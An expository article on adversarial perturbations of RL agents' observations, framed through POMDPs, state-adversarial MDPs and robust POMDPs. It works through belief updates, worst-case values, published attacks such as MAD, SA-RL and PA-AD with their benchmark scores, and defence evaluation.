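# Adversarial observation perturbations as partial observability caused by an adversary

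## States, observations and beliefs

Adversarial observation perturbations are changes that an opponent makes to the observations a decision-making program receives, with the aim of making the program act badly. The opponent doesn't change the world itself. For example, a car may stay where it is in its lane while the position sent to its controller shifts by a few centimetres. This resembles the problem engineers have long had with poor sensors, where a program can't observe the true situation and must act on evidence about it. The theory of acting on such evidence was developed in operations research in the 1960s and 1970s, and it assumes that errors come from chance. Researchers study these attacks in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. They take much of their vocabulary from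 the older theory.

### Acting when the state is visible

A state describes the agent's situation in enough detail that knowing the past would not improve predictions of what comes next. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a Markov decision process (MDP) as a tuple $(S, A, T, R)$, where $S$ is a finite set of states, $A$ is a finite set of actions, $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s, a)$ is the expected reward for taking that action. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

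To total rewards over time, the agent usually multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. This keeps the sum finite however long the process runs. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues at each step. Many definitions include the discount factor in the tuple, along with a distribution over starting states.

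A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP it can be a plain table with one action for each state, or one set of action probabilities for each state. The value of a policy at state $s$ is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy from then on. For a policy that picks one action per state, the value satisfies

$$V^\pi(s) = R(s, \pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^\pi(s').$$

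*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates the equation with a corridor of three cells, left, middle and right. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. For an agent that always steps right, the value of the middle cell satisfies $V = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, which gives 0.976. The value of the left cell is 0.857, because the same reward comes later.

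In a finite MDP with discounting, there is a policy that is optimal from every starting state and needs no memory or randomness. These guarantees depend on the agent observing the state.

### Acting when the state is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends the tuple to $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$. Here $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and the observation kernel $O(o \mid s', a)$ is the probability that the agent receives observation $o$ after taking action $a$ and reaching true state $s'$. The agent no longer sees the true state, but its rewards still depend on it.

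The kernel can describe different sensor defects. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a noisy sensor in a problem with two states and two readings, where the matching reading has probability 0.8 and the other 0.2. If both states instead produce the first reading with probability 1, the sensor gives no information about the state. Real sensors often mix the two defects, as when a robot can barely tell one corridor door from another and sometimes misses a door altogether.

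Spaan also repeats a 1994 example by Singh and colleagues that shows why such an agent needs memory. Two states look identical. In each, one action moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of $r$, while the other action leaves it in place and gives $-r$. The rewarded action differs between the states. With $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that saw the state would earn 1 at every step, for a value of 10. An agent that maps its current observation to a fixed action always takes the same action, so it crosses at most once and then receives −1 at every step, for a value of at best −8. Tossing a coin at each step raises the value to 0. An agent that remembers its last action and alternates gets at least 8, because only its first move can be wrong.

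### Updating a belief

An agent could remember its whole history of actions and observations, but that history grows without limit. POMDP researchers replace it with a belief, a probability distribution $b$ over the states, where $b(s)$ is the probability of $s$ given everything the agent has done and seen. Keeping only the most likely state would not be enough. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent has to account for its uncertainty, because a lost robot may do better to read a sign than to act on its best guess of where it is.

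Suppose the agent holds belief $b$, takes action $a$ and then receives observation $o$. It forms its new belief $b'$ in two steps, which *Adaptive Belief Discretization for POMDP Planning* (2021) writes as separate equations.

The agent first predicts. Ignoring $o$ for the moment, it asks where the action has probably taken it. It could have arrived in $s'$ from any state $s$, so it adds up the routes and weights each by its belief in the starting point:

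$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

This is the law of total probability. By the Markov property, the agent can use $T(s' \mid s, a)$ regardless of how it reached $s$.

Then it corrects. Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of evidence given a hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, yields

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\, \bar b(s')}{\eta}, \qquad \eta = \sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'', a)\, \bar b(s'').$$

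The update raises the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowers the probability of the others. The denominator $\eta$ makes the new belief sum to 1 and is the probability the agent would have assigned to $o$ before observing it. If $\eta$ is zero, the update is undefined.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with four cells in a row, numbered from west to east, where cell 3 is the goal. The agent recognises the goal when it is there, but the other three cells look the same. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall has no effect. The agent starts with belief 1/3 in each of cells 1, 2 and 4 and moves east. The prediction step gives the four cells probabilities 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent does not see the goal, so the correction step sets the third probability to zero and divides the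 others by $\eta = 0.667$, giving 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. The agent then moves east again and still does not see the goal, which raises its belief in cell 4 to 0.736.

### Why the belief can replace the history

Statisticians call a summary sufficient when the full data would add nothing to it. According to Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, a sufficient memory for a POMDP agent must give the same probabilities for the current state as the complete history does and, together with the next action, the same probabilities for the next observation.

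The belief meets both conditions, by induction over time. At the start, the belief is the prior, so it agrees with the empty history. If it agrees with the history at one step, the predict-and-correct update makes it agree at the next step too, because the update applies the rules of probability to $b$, $a$ and $o$. The probability of the next observation is $\eta$, which can be computed from the belief, the action and the model. The expected reward, $\sum_s b(s) R(s, a)$, also depends on the past only through $b$. Two histories that end in the same belief therefore give the same probabilities of future observations and the same expected rewards under any plan the agent follows from there, so the agent loses no expected reward by forgetting which history occurred.

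It follows that every POMDP is an MDP in disguise, one whose states are beliefs. The best achievable value satisfies

$$V(b) = \max_{a} \Big[ \sum_{s} b(s) R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b, a)\, V(b^{a,o}) \Big],$$

where $b^{a,o}$ is the updated belief. The price is that beliefs form a continuum even when the states are few, and exact solution is practical only for small problems. Sufficiency also depends on the model having the form given above. Hauskrecht mentions POMDPs in which observations or actions take effect after a delay, and there the belief over current states is not enough.

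In the belief MDP, the agent appears to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. Kaelbling and colleagues, who point this out, explain that the expected reward is real because the agent computes its belief from a correct model of the transitions and the sensor, so the belief equals the true probability of each state. This explanation fails when the observation kernel is wrong. The updated belief still sums to 1, but its probabilities may not match how often each state occurs, and an agent that maximises expected reward under them can be confidently wrong.

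### A sensor that is right 85% of the time

Suppose an object is on the left or the right with equal probability. It does not move, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. A sensor reports the correct side with probability 0.85, and its errors on different readings are independent. The first reading is "left". The correction step multiplies the starting belief in each side, 0.5, by the probability of reading "left" if the object is on that side. This gives 0.425 for "left" and 0.075 for "right". Dividing by their sum, $\eta = 0.5$, gives a belief of 0.85 in "left".

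A second "left" reading raises the belief to $0.85^2 / (0.85^2 + 0.15^2) = 0.970$, and a third raises it to 0.995, with cubes in place of squares. The calculation is shorter in odds, the ratio of the probability of "left" to that of "right". Each "left" reading multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, and each "right" reading divides them by the same factor. The belief therefore depends only on the difference between the number of "left" and "right" readings. This difference is a sufficient statistic, so the agent can discard the order of the readings and their total number.

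Kaelbling and colleagues use a sensor of this quality in their tiger problem. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. The table shows the agent's expected reward for opening the right-hand door immediately after hearing the tiger on the left several times in a row.

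| "Left" readings | Odds of "left" | Belief in "left" | Expected payoff of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 5.67 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 32.1 | 0.970 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 182 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

If the game has no fixed end and the agent starts from even odds, its best policy is to keep listening until one side leads by two observations. If the sensor is right only 65% of the time, the best policy is to wait for a lead of five.

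These beliefs climb quickly because the agent in the example knows its sensor's error rate. An agent that assumes its sensor is 85% accurate when the real figure is 65% will reach a belief of 0.995 after three "left" readings, although the evidence supports only about 0.865. In general, Spaan states that an agent can use the belief construction only if it knows the transition and observation functions.

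The errors are also independent given the state, which is why we can multiply by 5.67 each time. Readings may well be correlated before the state is known. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the encoders on a robot's two wheels, which tend to agree because both respond to the distance travelled. Once that distance is known, one encoder's reading gives no further information about the other's. If a sensor made a single error and then repeated it, the assumption would fail. Three of its readings would give no more information than one, so the belief should stay at 0.85.

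The remaining assumption is that the observation, drawn from $O(o \mid s', a)$, does not depend on the agent's policy once the true state and the action are given. In the tiger example, the microphone makes the same errors whatever policy the agent follows, but an adversary who chooses the reading may have studied that policy first. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, describe the sensor of a POMDP as "only stochastic, not adversarial".

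### Small perturbations, divergence and zero-sum games

An opponent who could show the agent anything would leave it with no evidence, so researchers limit what the opponent may do. The usual limit, that the change to the input must be small, comes from work on image classifiers. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a neural network's input, designed to make the output wrong. In the standard example, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that a person cannot tell from the first.

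A perturbation is small if the perturbed input stays within the epsilon-ball, the set of all inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) defines the attacker's options this way and names the Euclidean distance and the maximum norm as the two most popular distances. Under the maximum norm, a ball with $\epsilon = 0.01$ contains every input whose coordinates each differ from the original by at most 0.01.

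Projected gradient descent is a common way to search the ball for a damaging input. The attacker starts from a random point in the ball, computes how the network's error changes with each coordinate of the input, takes a small step that raises the error, moves back to the nearest point of the ball if the step leaves it, and repeats. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it arguably the most widely used gradient-based attack. An older method takes a single step of fixed size, which is faster but, as *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes, leaves much of the ball unexplored. Projected gradient descent is still a local search, so its failure to find a damaging input does not prove that none exists.

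Comparing two beliefs, or a policy's action probabilities at two nearby inputs, takes a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

the average, under $P$, of the log-ratio between the two. It is zero only when the distributions are equal, and it is infinite if $Q$ gives no probability to something that $P$ allows. It is not a distance in the strict sense, because the order matters. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the belief (0.85, 0.15) from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.27, and in the other direction it is 0.34.

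In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If $u(\pi, \sigma)$ is the first player's expected payoff when the players use strategies $\pi$ and $\sigma$, the minimax value $\max_\pi \min_\sigma u(\pi, \sigma)$ is the highest expected payoff the first player can guarantee. When each player has finitely many actions and may randomise, swapping the maximum and the minimum does not change the value. Garrido-Merchán's example is matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and the first wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the first player always shows heads, an opponent who notices can win every round by showing tails. The first player can guarantee an average of zero, the value of the game, by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability.

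## How a chosen observation differs from a noisy one

A formal model of chosen observations needs to specify what the adversary knows, what it may show the agent and what it cannot change. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) defined such a model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The SA-MDP adds $B$ to an ordinary MDP, giving the tuple $(S, A, B, R, T, \gamma)$. For each true state $s$, the perturbation set $B(s)$ contains the states that the adversary may show the agent.

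At each step the adversary sees $s$ and picks an observation $\hat s$ from $B(s)$. The agent sees only $\hat s$ and draws an action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)$. The reward $R(s, a)$ and the next state, drawn from $T(\cdot \mid s, a)$, both depend on the true state. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that receives a wrong GPS position, plans a sensible route from that position, and drives into a wall.

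The set $B(s)$ usually contains points near $s$, such as all those within a distance $\epsilon$. The original analysis also assumes that the adversary follows a fixed rule $\nu$, so that $\hat s = \nu(s)$ depends only on the current state. This assumption suits most attacks on trained neural networks, because the network no longer changes and the same input leads to the same perturbation.

In an SA-MDP, the adversary can't move the agent or change how the world responds to it. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that a false observation therefore affects the future only if it changes the agent's action at that step. An attack on the transition probabilities would affect everything that follows, whatever the agent decided.

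### The value of a policy under the worst adversary

Suppose the agent has a memoryless policy $\pi$ and the adversary knows it. The lowest value to which the adversary can bring the agent from state $s$ satisfies

$$\underline{V}^\pi(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat s) \Big[ R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, \underline{V}^\pi(s') \Big].$$

This is the usual equation for the value of a policy with a minimum in front. The action depends on $\hat s$, but its consequences depend on $s$. The equation can be solved by starting from any guess at the values, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the next guess. Zhang and colleagues prove that this converges, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

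Their example has three states in a cycle and two actions, staying and moving on. The agent earns 1 for moving out of state 1 and 1 for staying in state 2 or state 3, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. An agent that sees the true state can earn 1 at every step, for a value of 100. If the adversary can show any of the three states, it shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, so the agent stays and earns nothing. It shows state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3, so the agent moves on and again earns nothing. Starting from a guess of 100, repeating the substitution gives 99, then 98.01, and so on toward 0.

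A policy that tosses a coin in every state has a value of 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores its observations. That value is poor for the MDP but relatively much better for the SA-MDP. Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one, and there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state.

### What the noise model leaves out

In a POMDP, the observation kernel is part of the problem definition, and the agent takes it into account when planning. An SA-MDP replaces the kernel with the adversary's rule, which the adversary can choose after studying the agent's policy.

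In the three-state example, suppose the agent learns the adversary's rule and the adversary then sticks to it. An observation of state 2 means that the agent is in state 1, so it should move on. An observation of state 1 means that it is in state 2 or 3, so it should stay. This policy earns 1 at every step, the same as if the agent saw the true states, although every observation is false. But if the adversary can respond, it will show states 1 and 2 truthfully and show state 3 as state 2. The agent then takes the wrong action in every state, and its value is 0 again.

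An adversary also decides when the errors occur. If a drive has 100 sensor readings and only the one at a junction matters for safety, a sensor that errs independently on 1% of readings misreads the junction in one drive out of 100. An adversary who alters one reading per drive causes the same error rate, but can alter the junction reading every time.

An adversary can also choose errors that work together over several steps. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) compares an adversary that keeps the agent from its best action at each step with one that leads the agent step by step into a trap. The second may have to pass up the most damaging observation now to cause a worse outcome later. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) computed such an attack in a small grid with one target and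 several traps, where the adversary could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell. An agent that reached the target easily without the adversary repeatedly entered a trap when attacked. The agent used a plain table of actions, so the fault lay in its policy, not in the quirks of neural networks.

### Ten readings from a sensor that is wrong 15% of the time

The belief update in the previous section depends on more than the error rate. Suppose again that an object is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and that the agent now receives ten "left" readings in a row.

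Suppose an object is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a sensor reports "left" ten times. If each reading is wrong with probability 0.15, independently of the others, the odds that the object is on the left are $(0.85/0.15)^{10}$, or about 34 million to one. Now suppose instead that, with probability 0.15, an opponent has taken over the sensor and makes every reading false, and that otherwise every reading is true. Any single reading is still wrong 15% of the time, but ten "left" readings now have probability 0.85 if the object is on the left and 0.15 if it is on the right, the same as one "left" reading. The belief that the object is on the left is therefore 0.85 after the first reading and stays there.

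In the tiger problem, an agent that assumed independent errors would open the door expecting to gain almost 10. With the shared fault, its true expected payoff is −6.5, the same as after a single reading.

An agent may not know which kind of sensor it has. If it gives the two kinds equal probability at the start, its belief in "left" after $n$ "left" readings is

$$\frac{0.85^n + 0.85}{0.85^n + 0.15^n + 1}.$$

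| "Left" readings in a row | Independent errors | Shared fault | Either, with equal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.85 | 0.905 |
| 10 | 0.99999997 | 0.85 | 0.875 |
| 20 | almost 1 | 0.85 | 0.856 |

The last column rises and then falls because a sensor with independent errors is unlikely to produce a long run without a single disagreement. Such a run is evidence for the shared fault, so more agreement eventually makes the agent less sure.

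A problem with a shared fault can still be modelled as a POMDP. The agent can include the sensor's condition in the state, which gives four states instead of two (left or right, with a sensor that reports correctly or falsely), and update its belief as before. This works because the opponent in the example always lies. If it could choose when to lie based on the agent's policy, the agent would have no fixed probabilities to put into the larger model.

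### When the worst adversary behaves like noise

In some problems the noise model gives the right answer even though the adversary can choose what to report. Suppose the object is again on the left or the right with equal probability and does not move. The agent receives an odd number $n$ of readings and then makes one guess, which earns 1 if correct. The adversary gains control of each reading independently with probability $q < 1/2$ and may then report either side. Readings it does not control are true.

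If the adversary lies whenever it can, each reading is wrong independently with probability $q$, as with a noisy sensor. Since $q$ is below one half, the agent does best to guess the side with the most readings.

If the agent's policy is fixed at majority vote, the agent guesses wrong exactly when more than half of the readings are false. Another false reading can turn a correct guess into a wrong one but never the reverse, so the adversary can do no better than to lie at every opportunity, even if it remembers everything it has reported so far.

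Majority vote and constant lying are therefore best replies to each other. The agent can't do better than to compute its belief as though the errors were noise at rate $q$. When $q = 0.15$, it guesses correctly with probability 0.939 after three readings and 0.973 after five.

A noisy sensor and an adversary don't always have the same effect. If $q$ is 0.6, a noisy sensor that is wrong 60% of the time is still useful, because the agent can assume the opposite of each reading. An adversary with the same chance of controlling each reading would prevent this by falsifying only five out of six of the readings it controls. Half of all readings would then be wrong, which would leave the agent with no information.

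An adversary can also be less harmful than noise. Suppose it can alter any one of three readings. Majority vote is then always right, because the two true readings outvote the false one. A noisy sensor with the same one-third error rate sometimes gets two or three readings wrong, so majority vote is right only 74% of the time. The limit on how many readings the adversary can alter outweighs its advantage in choosing which one.

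### Whether a POMDP can describe the attack

The literature seems to disagree about whether a POMDP can express this setting. Zhang and colleagues (2020) state that it can't, because a POMDP's conditional observation probabilities don't capture a worst case. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, agree, explaining that a POMDP's observation probabilities are fixed, while here they depend on the adversary's policy. But Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove that an SA-MDP can be reduced to a POMDP, and Belaire and colleagues call this reduction well known.

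The two claims are about different problems. The 2021 proof takes the adversary's policy as given. Let $\nu(\hat s \mid s)$ be the probability that the adversary shows $\hat s$ when the truth is $s$. Then the agent faces a POMDP whose observations are the states that the adversary ever shows, with the kernel

$$O(\hat s \mid s) = \nu(\hat s \mid s).$$

The predict-and-correct update is valid with this kernel. Without an attack, the kernel assigns probability 1 to the true state, and the POMDP is an ordinary MDP.

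If the adversary may respond, the order of the choices changes. With $V(\pi, \nu)$ for the agent's value from some starting point, the two problems are

$$\max_{\pi} V(\pi, \nu) \ \text{ for a given } \nu \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\pi} \min_{\nu} V(\pi, \nu).$$

The agent faces a POMDP only when the adversary's rule is fixed. If the adversary adapts to the agent's policy, each policy has its own worst kernel, so the agent can't compare policies under a single kernel. In the three-state example, an agent that knows the adversary's fixed rule gets a value of 100, but the same policy gets 0 once the adversary adapts.

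The reduction requires the adversary's policy to stay the same when the agent changes its own. An adversary with a memory can meet this condition, and the agent can then treat that memory as part of the hidden state.

Schott and colleagues describe both noisy and chosen observations with one formula. They draw $\phi$, an alteration of the environment (here, a change to the observation function), from a distribution $\Phi(\phi \mid \pi)$ that may depend on the agent's policy $\pi$. If the distribution is the same for every policy, the agent faces noise, though it may not know how much. If the distribution varies with $\pi$, something in the environment is responding to the agent.

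For the grid with traps, Zhang and colleagues (2021) fixed the adversary that had ruined the original policy and used a standard solver on the resulting POMDP. The controller it produced had eight memory states and earned close to the full reward despite the attack. This shows that memory can help against a known adversary, but it does not guarantee that the controller would withstand an adversary that had studied it.

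Training has the same limitation, because an agent that trains against one attack learns to solve the POMDP that attack defines. Belaire and colleagues note that such training works against known attacks, but that new ones still succeed. Outside an experiment, the agent rarely has access to $\nu$. It could instead prepare for a set of possible kernels, or treat the adversary as a player in a game.

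### The adversary's own decision problem

With the roles reversed, the problem is easier. Fix a memoryless agent policy $\pi$ and consider the choice from the adversary's side. The adversary sees the true state, and its action is the observation $\hat s$ that it shows. From its point of view, the agent is part of the environment. Showing $\hat s$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability

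$$\hat T(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, T(s' \mid s, a),$$

and gives the adversary the expected reward

$$\hat R(s, \hat s) = - \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, R(s, a).$$

Both depend only on the current state and the adversary's current action, so this is an MDP. If $W$ is the adversary's best value, it satisfies

$$W(s) = \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \Big[ \hat R(s, \hat s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s, \hat s)\, W(s') \Big].$$

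Replacing $W$ with $-\underline{V}^\pi$ turns this into the worst-case equation given earlier. Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove the result in a slightly different form. They let the adversary show any state but penalize it so heavily for leaving $B(s)$ that it never does.

The standard results about MDPs now apply to the adversary, so in a finite problem it needs neither memory nor randomness. The worst "sensor" for a fixed memoryless policy therefore always shows the same false state in the same true state. If the agent's policy has memory, the state of the adversary's MDP must include the contents of that memory. The adversary can track them because it chose the observations and can see the actions.

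An adversary attacking a fixed agent solves an MDP, while an agent defending itself against a fixed adversary solves a POMDP, which is much harder. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the attacker's result to other kinds of tampering, showing that the attacker can find its best attack by solving a higher-level MDP, whichever part of the interaction it can reach.

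### Attacks that researchers use as tests

Solving the adversary's MDP exactly is practical only when there are few states. For agents that observe camera images or dozens of joint angles, researchers use approximate attacks.

The simpler attacks work one step at a time. MinBest searches $B(s)$ for the observation that makes the agent least likely to take its preferred action. It needs a finite list of actions, as in a video game. Another attack uses projected gradient descent (PGD), the search method described in the previous section, to change the agent's chosen action, and is also called PGD. In 2020 experiments, Zhang and colleagues let this attack change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the full brightness range. An undefended agent's score in the video game *Pong* fell from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum.

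In the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, the attacker searches for the observation $\hat s$ that most changes the agent's action probabilities, as measured by the divergence $D(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s))$. This divergence is at its minimum at the true state $s$, where its gradient is zero, so the attacker adds random noise to $s$ before starting the search.

Zhang and colleagues derived MAD from a bound on the harm an adversary can do. The largest loss of value is at most

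$$2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] \max |R|$$

times the largest total variation distance between $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ and $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)$, which is the biggest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of actions. If the actions hardly change, the agent can't lose much. The bound is loose, however. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is 19,802, although no policy can lose more than 100. The bound therefore rules something out only when the distance is below about 0.005.

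A large change of action may also be harmless, for example if the agent can pass an obstacle equally well on either side. MAD doesn't take rewards into account, so it can't distinguish such a change from a disastrous one. Sun and colleagues prove that the common one-step attacks, including MAD, can fail to find the strongest adversary.

Attacks that look ahead have to learn from the agent's behaviour over time. Zhang and colleagues (2021) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a neural network on the adversary's MDP, an attack now known as SA-RL. It requires running the agent but not access to the agent's internal workings. But each action is a complete false observation, so in a video game the attack has to choose a value for every pixel.

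Sun and colleagues' attack, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), divides this task in two. A learned "director" selects a direction in which to push the agent's action probabilities, or a target action if the agent's policy is deterministic. An "actor", which needs no training, then searches $B(s)$ for the observation that pushes the agent furthest in that direction. In an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions, however many pixels the screen has. Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director yields an optimal adversary. The actor needs access to the agent's network, so the attack suits developers testing their own agents.

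The table gives average scores that Sun and colleagues measured for agents trained without any defence. The first four tasks use simulated walking robots, and the last two are Atari games. Within each row, the random noise and the chosen perturbations have the same size limit.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | MAD | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 2101 | 1410 | 636 | 160 |
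| Walker | 4472 | 3007 | 2869 | 1086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 5486 | 1836 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5687 | 5261 | 1759 | −872 | −2580 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 44,725 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |

Random noise lowers the Hopper agent's score by a third, but in every row the strongest attack does far more damage than noise within the same limit. In Pong the limit was 0.0002 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about a twentieth of one grey level in a standard image. Noise of that size had no effect on the score, while PA-AD made the agent lose every point.

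The table also shows that an agent can look safe because an attack failed. SA-RL barely affects the two Atari agents because it didn't find a good adversary in the available training time, while PA-AD reduces the same agents to the lowest possible score. In HalfCheetah, SA-RL does more damage, even though PA-AD's formulation is proven optimal. The proof assumes the director is solved exactly, but the experiments use a trained approximation. An agent's score under attack is therefore only an upper limit on its score against the worst adversary.

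This has also affected how defences are assessed. Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained agents to act similarly on neighbouring observations. In Ant, one such agent scored 2511 under SA-RL, the strongest attack when it appeared in 2021, but −1296 under PA-AD, which appeared later that year. Sun and colleagues then trained an agent against PA-AD, and it scored 2986 under that attack. Belaire and colleagues still used these attacks in their more recent tests, with MAD and PGD as the short-sighted opponents and PA-AD as the one that plans.

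## Sensors whose error rates are known only within a range

A manufacturer may promise only that a sensor is right between 70% and 90% of the time. An ordinary POMDP can't describe this sensor, because it needs one exact observation kernel. There is no opponent either. The model for this case is the robust POMDP, which replaces the kernel with a set $\mathcal{O}$ of kernels. The agent looks for the policy that does best under the worst kernel in the set:

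$$\max_{\pi} \min_{O \in \mathcal{O}} V(\pi, O).$$

Researchers use the name "nature" for the imagined player who chooses the worst kernel from the set. The set may also cover the transition probabilities, which are the focus of most of the theory.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, dates active research on the version with visible states to the mid-2000s. Osogami extended the idea to hidden states in *Robust partially observable Markov decision process* (2015), and Rasouli and Saghafian followed with a working paper in 2018. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Osogami mentioned zero-sum games in a proof, while Rasouli and Saghafian matched the optimal policies of their model to the equilibrium of such a game. Bovy and colleagues also found that papers on robust POMDPs make different assumptions about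 nature, often without stating them, and that these assumptions change the answer.

### From one belief to a set of beliefs

In the earlier example, the object is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If the sensor's accuracy $p$ is somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9, the belief in "left" after one "left" reading equals $p$, so the agent has a set of beliefs from 0.7 to 0.9. After two "left" readings, the odds of "left" are $(p/(1-p))^2$, and the set runs from 0.845 to 0.988.

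If the readings disagree, the agent needs to know whether the sensor's accuracy can change between them. Suppose the sensor reads "left" and then "right". If its accuracy is constant, the two readings cancel and the belief returns to exactly 0.5. If its accuracy can change, the first reading may have been 90% accurate and the second 70%. The odds of "left" are then $9 \times 3/7$, which gives a belief of 0.794. Swapping the two accuracies gives 0.206.

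The accuracy may also stay the same over time but differ between the two sides. Let $p_L$ be the probability of a correct reading when the object is on the left, and $p_R$ the probability when it is on the right. After one reading of each kind, the odds of "left" are

$$\frac{p_L (1 - p_L)}{p_R (1 - p_R)},$$

which can be anything from 3/7 to 7/3. The belief is then between 0.3 and 0.7.

A set of kernels is rectangular if nature can pick the error probabilities for each state independently, which makes the set a product, $\mathcal{O} = \prod_s \mathcal{O}(s)$. In the example, the allowed pairs $(p_L, p_R)$ fill a square. If the two accuracies must be equal, only the square's diagonal remains, and the set is not rectangular.

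| Readings | One accuracy, picked once | Separate accuracies, picked once | Accuracy picked afresh for each reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 "left" | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 3 "left" | 0.927 to 0.999 | 0.927 to 0.999 | 0.927 to 0.999 |
| 1 "left", 1 "right" | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| 5 "left", 5 "right" | 0.50 | 0.014 to 0.986 | 0.001 to 0.999 |

In the last row, ten evenly split readings either leave the agent's belief unchanged or allow almost any belief, depending on the assumptions, even though each reading was at least 70% accurate.

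In the tiger problem, an agent that opens the right-hand door after two "left" readings has an expected payoff between −7.1 and 8.7. After three, the expected payoff is at least 2.0. To expect a gain at every accuracy in the range, an agent therefore needs one more reading than it would if it knew its sensor was 85% accurate.

However, acting on the worst belief after every reading can be too cautious. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the object is on the left. Before any reading it is worth 0.5, whatever the sensor's accuracy. The lowest possible belief in "left" is 0.7 after a "left" reading and 0.1 after a "right" reading. If the two sides share one accuracy, each reading has probability one half, so an agent that prices the ticket at the lowest belief each time expects a price of 0.4. It would therefore pay to avoid a free look at the sensor. The agent wrongly assumes an accuracy of 0.7 after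 a "left" reading and 0.9 after a "right" reading, although the accuracy is fixed before the reading appears. The formula at the start of this section avoids this because it takes the minimum over the value of the whole policy.

### When nature picks, and what it knows

When the agent can see the state and the set is rectangular, it makes no difference whether nature picks once or afresh at each step. Bovy and colleagues credit this result to Iyengar (2005). The agent then has a best policy that needs no memory, so nature faces the same problem each time a state recurs and gains nothing by changing its pick. An agent that can't see the state usually needs memory, and nature can exploit what the agent remembers. Bovy and colleagues construct a small problem in which the agent can guarantee 66⅔ if nature picks once but only 65½ if nature picks afresh at each step.

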